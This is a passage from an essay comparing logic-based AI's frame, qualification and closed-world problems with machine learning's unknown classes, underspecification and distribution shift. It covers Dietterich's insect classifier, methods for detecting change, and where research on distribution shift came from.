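The closed-world assumption and the unknown class match most closely. In each case, somebody has treated a list as complete, and the system gives a definite answer even when the right one is not on the list. Dietterich's research group met this problem with a system that recognised 54 groups of stream insects in photographs. It did well on a separate test set, but samples from real streams also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the system had to assign each of these to one of the 54 groups.

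The group then let the classifier abstain when its confidence was low. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it wrongly rejected more than 20% of the known insects and wrongly accepted more than 20% of the unfamiliar objects. In another test, Dietterich and his colleagues trained a separate detector on the letters A and B and showed it the rest of the alphabet. The detector did better than a method based on the classifier's confidence, but to catch 95% of the new letters it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

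The match isn't perfect. A leaf usually looks different from an insect, so the photograph contains some evidence that it belongs to no known class, but a question about a missing flight contains no such evidence, because the city names are the same whether or not the flight exists. The entry in the table is "in part" because what counts as an unknown class depends only on the list of classes, while the harm depends on how often such objects turn up.

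Having several minimal logical models is also much like underspecification. In both cases, something irrelevant, such as the order of the defaults or the random seed, may determine which candidate is chosen until somebody adds a requirement that separates them. But a logician can write out both timelines of the shooting problem and see where they disagree, and a cautious program can then decline to predict whether Fred dies. An engineer with a single trained model has to train more models to find out whether they disagree.

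An omitted qualification only partly matches distribution shift, as the examples of the two towns and the braking distances show. The frame problem and side effects are the weakest match, because an agent that correctly predicts what will change may still have no reason to avoid breaking the vase.

The two fields have moved in opposite directions, as the third column of the table shows. Early logical systems often reached no conclusion, as in the telephone example. Defaults, successor state axioms and the closed-world assumption let them give definite answers, at the risk of confident mistakes. From the start, classifiers gave an answer for every input, and researchers have since worked on ways to make them abstain.

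### Has learning removed the need for a list?

Fauriat says machine learning practitioners tend to regard the frame problem as a relic of older AI, because their models learn what matters and nobody has to write it down. He replies that the choices about what matters have moved into the training data, the loss function and the design of the model, where they are harder to see.

The practitioners are right about a good deal. Juba notes that CYC, a project to write a huge knowledge base by hand, was difficult to scale, and that Valiant showed how a program could learn a large one from a reasonable amount of data. Language models also contain many facts about everyday conditions that no programmer entered, and Wu and colleagues found that the models fail to act on some of them.

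Learning removed the work of writing the conditions, but learned systems still depend on which situations people recorded and how often those situations occur. Fauriat also argues that scale "does not dissolve the frame problem; it obscures it". This is too sweeping, because a larger dataset that includes blocked tailpipes does close that gap. However, *Ask Your Distribution Shift* reports that starting from the same model, pre-trained on a large and varied dataset, can greatly improve robustness to some shifts but not to others.

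Statisticians also have a way to notice that conditions have changed without guessing the cause, which the logicians lacked. Dietterich describes a standard method that compares the most recent k observations with the k before them. In the example of the two towns, with k set to 20, two or more failures in twenty starts would happen about once in 5,000 such sets at the old failure rate of 0.1%, but more than 99% of the time at the new rate of 30%. Mechanics with these records could tell that something was wrong before anyone checked a tailpipe.

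The drawback is the delay, since about six of those twenty drivers would already be stuck. That is tolerable for cars that won't start, but not for an automated car whose first failure may kill a pedestrian.

Choosing how to respond to a change, once it has been noticed, requires some idea of whether the inputs leave out a relevant condition, which is the question the qualification problem raised. For example, one way of reweighting the training examples assumes that P(y | x) hasn't changed. In the pranksters' town the inputs look the same as before, so every example would keep a weight of 1 and the correction would do nothing.

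Dietterich also recommends causal models, because they can give good predictions in new situations as long as the causal variables are the same. Lifschitz's causal axioms for the shooting problem have a similar advantage. But somebody still has to check that the causal variables are the same.

### What the logicians solved

Another objection is that the frame problem is a poor guide to present failures because logicians have more or less solved it. This is largely right about the technical problem. A trained model that predicts a room's next state from its present one needs no separate axiom for each combination of action and fact, so the 10,000 frame axioms have no real counterpart in machine learning.

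*Reasoning about Action* (2011) argues that several proposed solutions to the qualification problem dealt only with a narrower version, in which a program derives preconditions from constraints it already has. For example, a program given the constraint that no engine can run with a blocked exhaust can derive that starting the engine requires a clear one. It can't derive anything about obstacles that none of its constraints cover, and the comparison with distribution shift concerns these obstacles.

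The wider version of the frame problem is also still used as a test. A high score on Oka's prompt about the city would be evidence about the question of relevance that Dennett and Fodor raised, but it would have little bearing on the problem McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969.

### Where research on distribution shift came from

Similar problems don't show that one field learned from the other, and the citations point mainly to statistics. Liu and colleagues base their definition of a shift in the inputs on one by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, whom they also cite for the method of reweighting examples. Dietterich traces methods for detecting changes over time to engineering and statistics. The earliest work he cites on such detection is by Page and dates from 1955, fourteen years before McCarthy and Hayes described the frame problem.

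In his address, Dietterich uses the qualification and ramification problems to explain why models are incomplete, but the methods he lists for detecting a shift and adapting to it come from statistics and machine learning.

Some terms passed from logic to machine learning, such as the "closed world assumptions" of Scheirer and colleagues. Amodei and colleagues also cite McCarthy and Hayes in their footnote on side effects. This suggests that the researchers knew the older ideas, but it does not show that they derived their methods from them.

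PAC-semantics draws on both traditions. Juba cites Valiant's work on learning alongside McCarthy, Reiter, and Hanks and McDermott. But the main motivation was to find a standard that learned rules could meet, and Juba calls its usefulness for the frame and qualification problems a "windfall".
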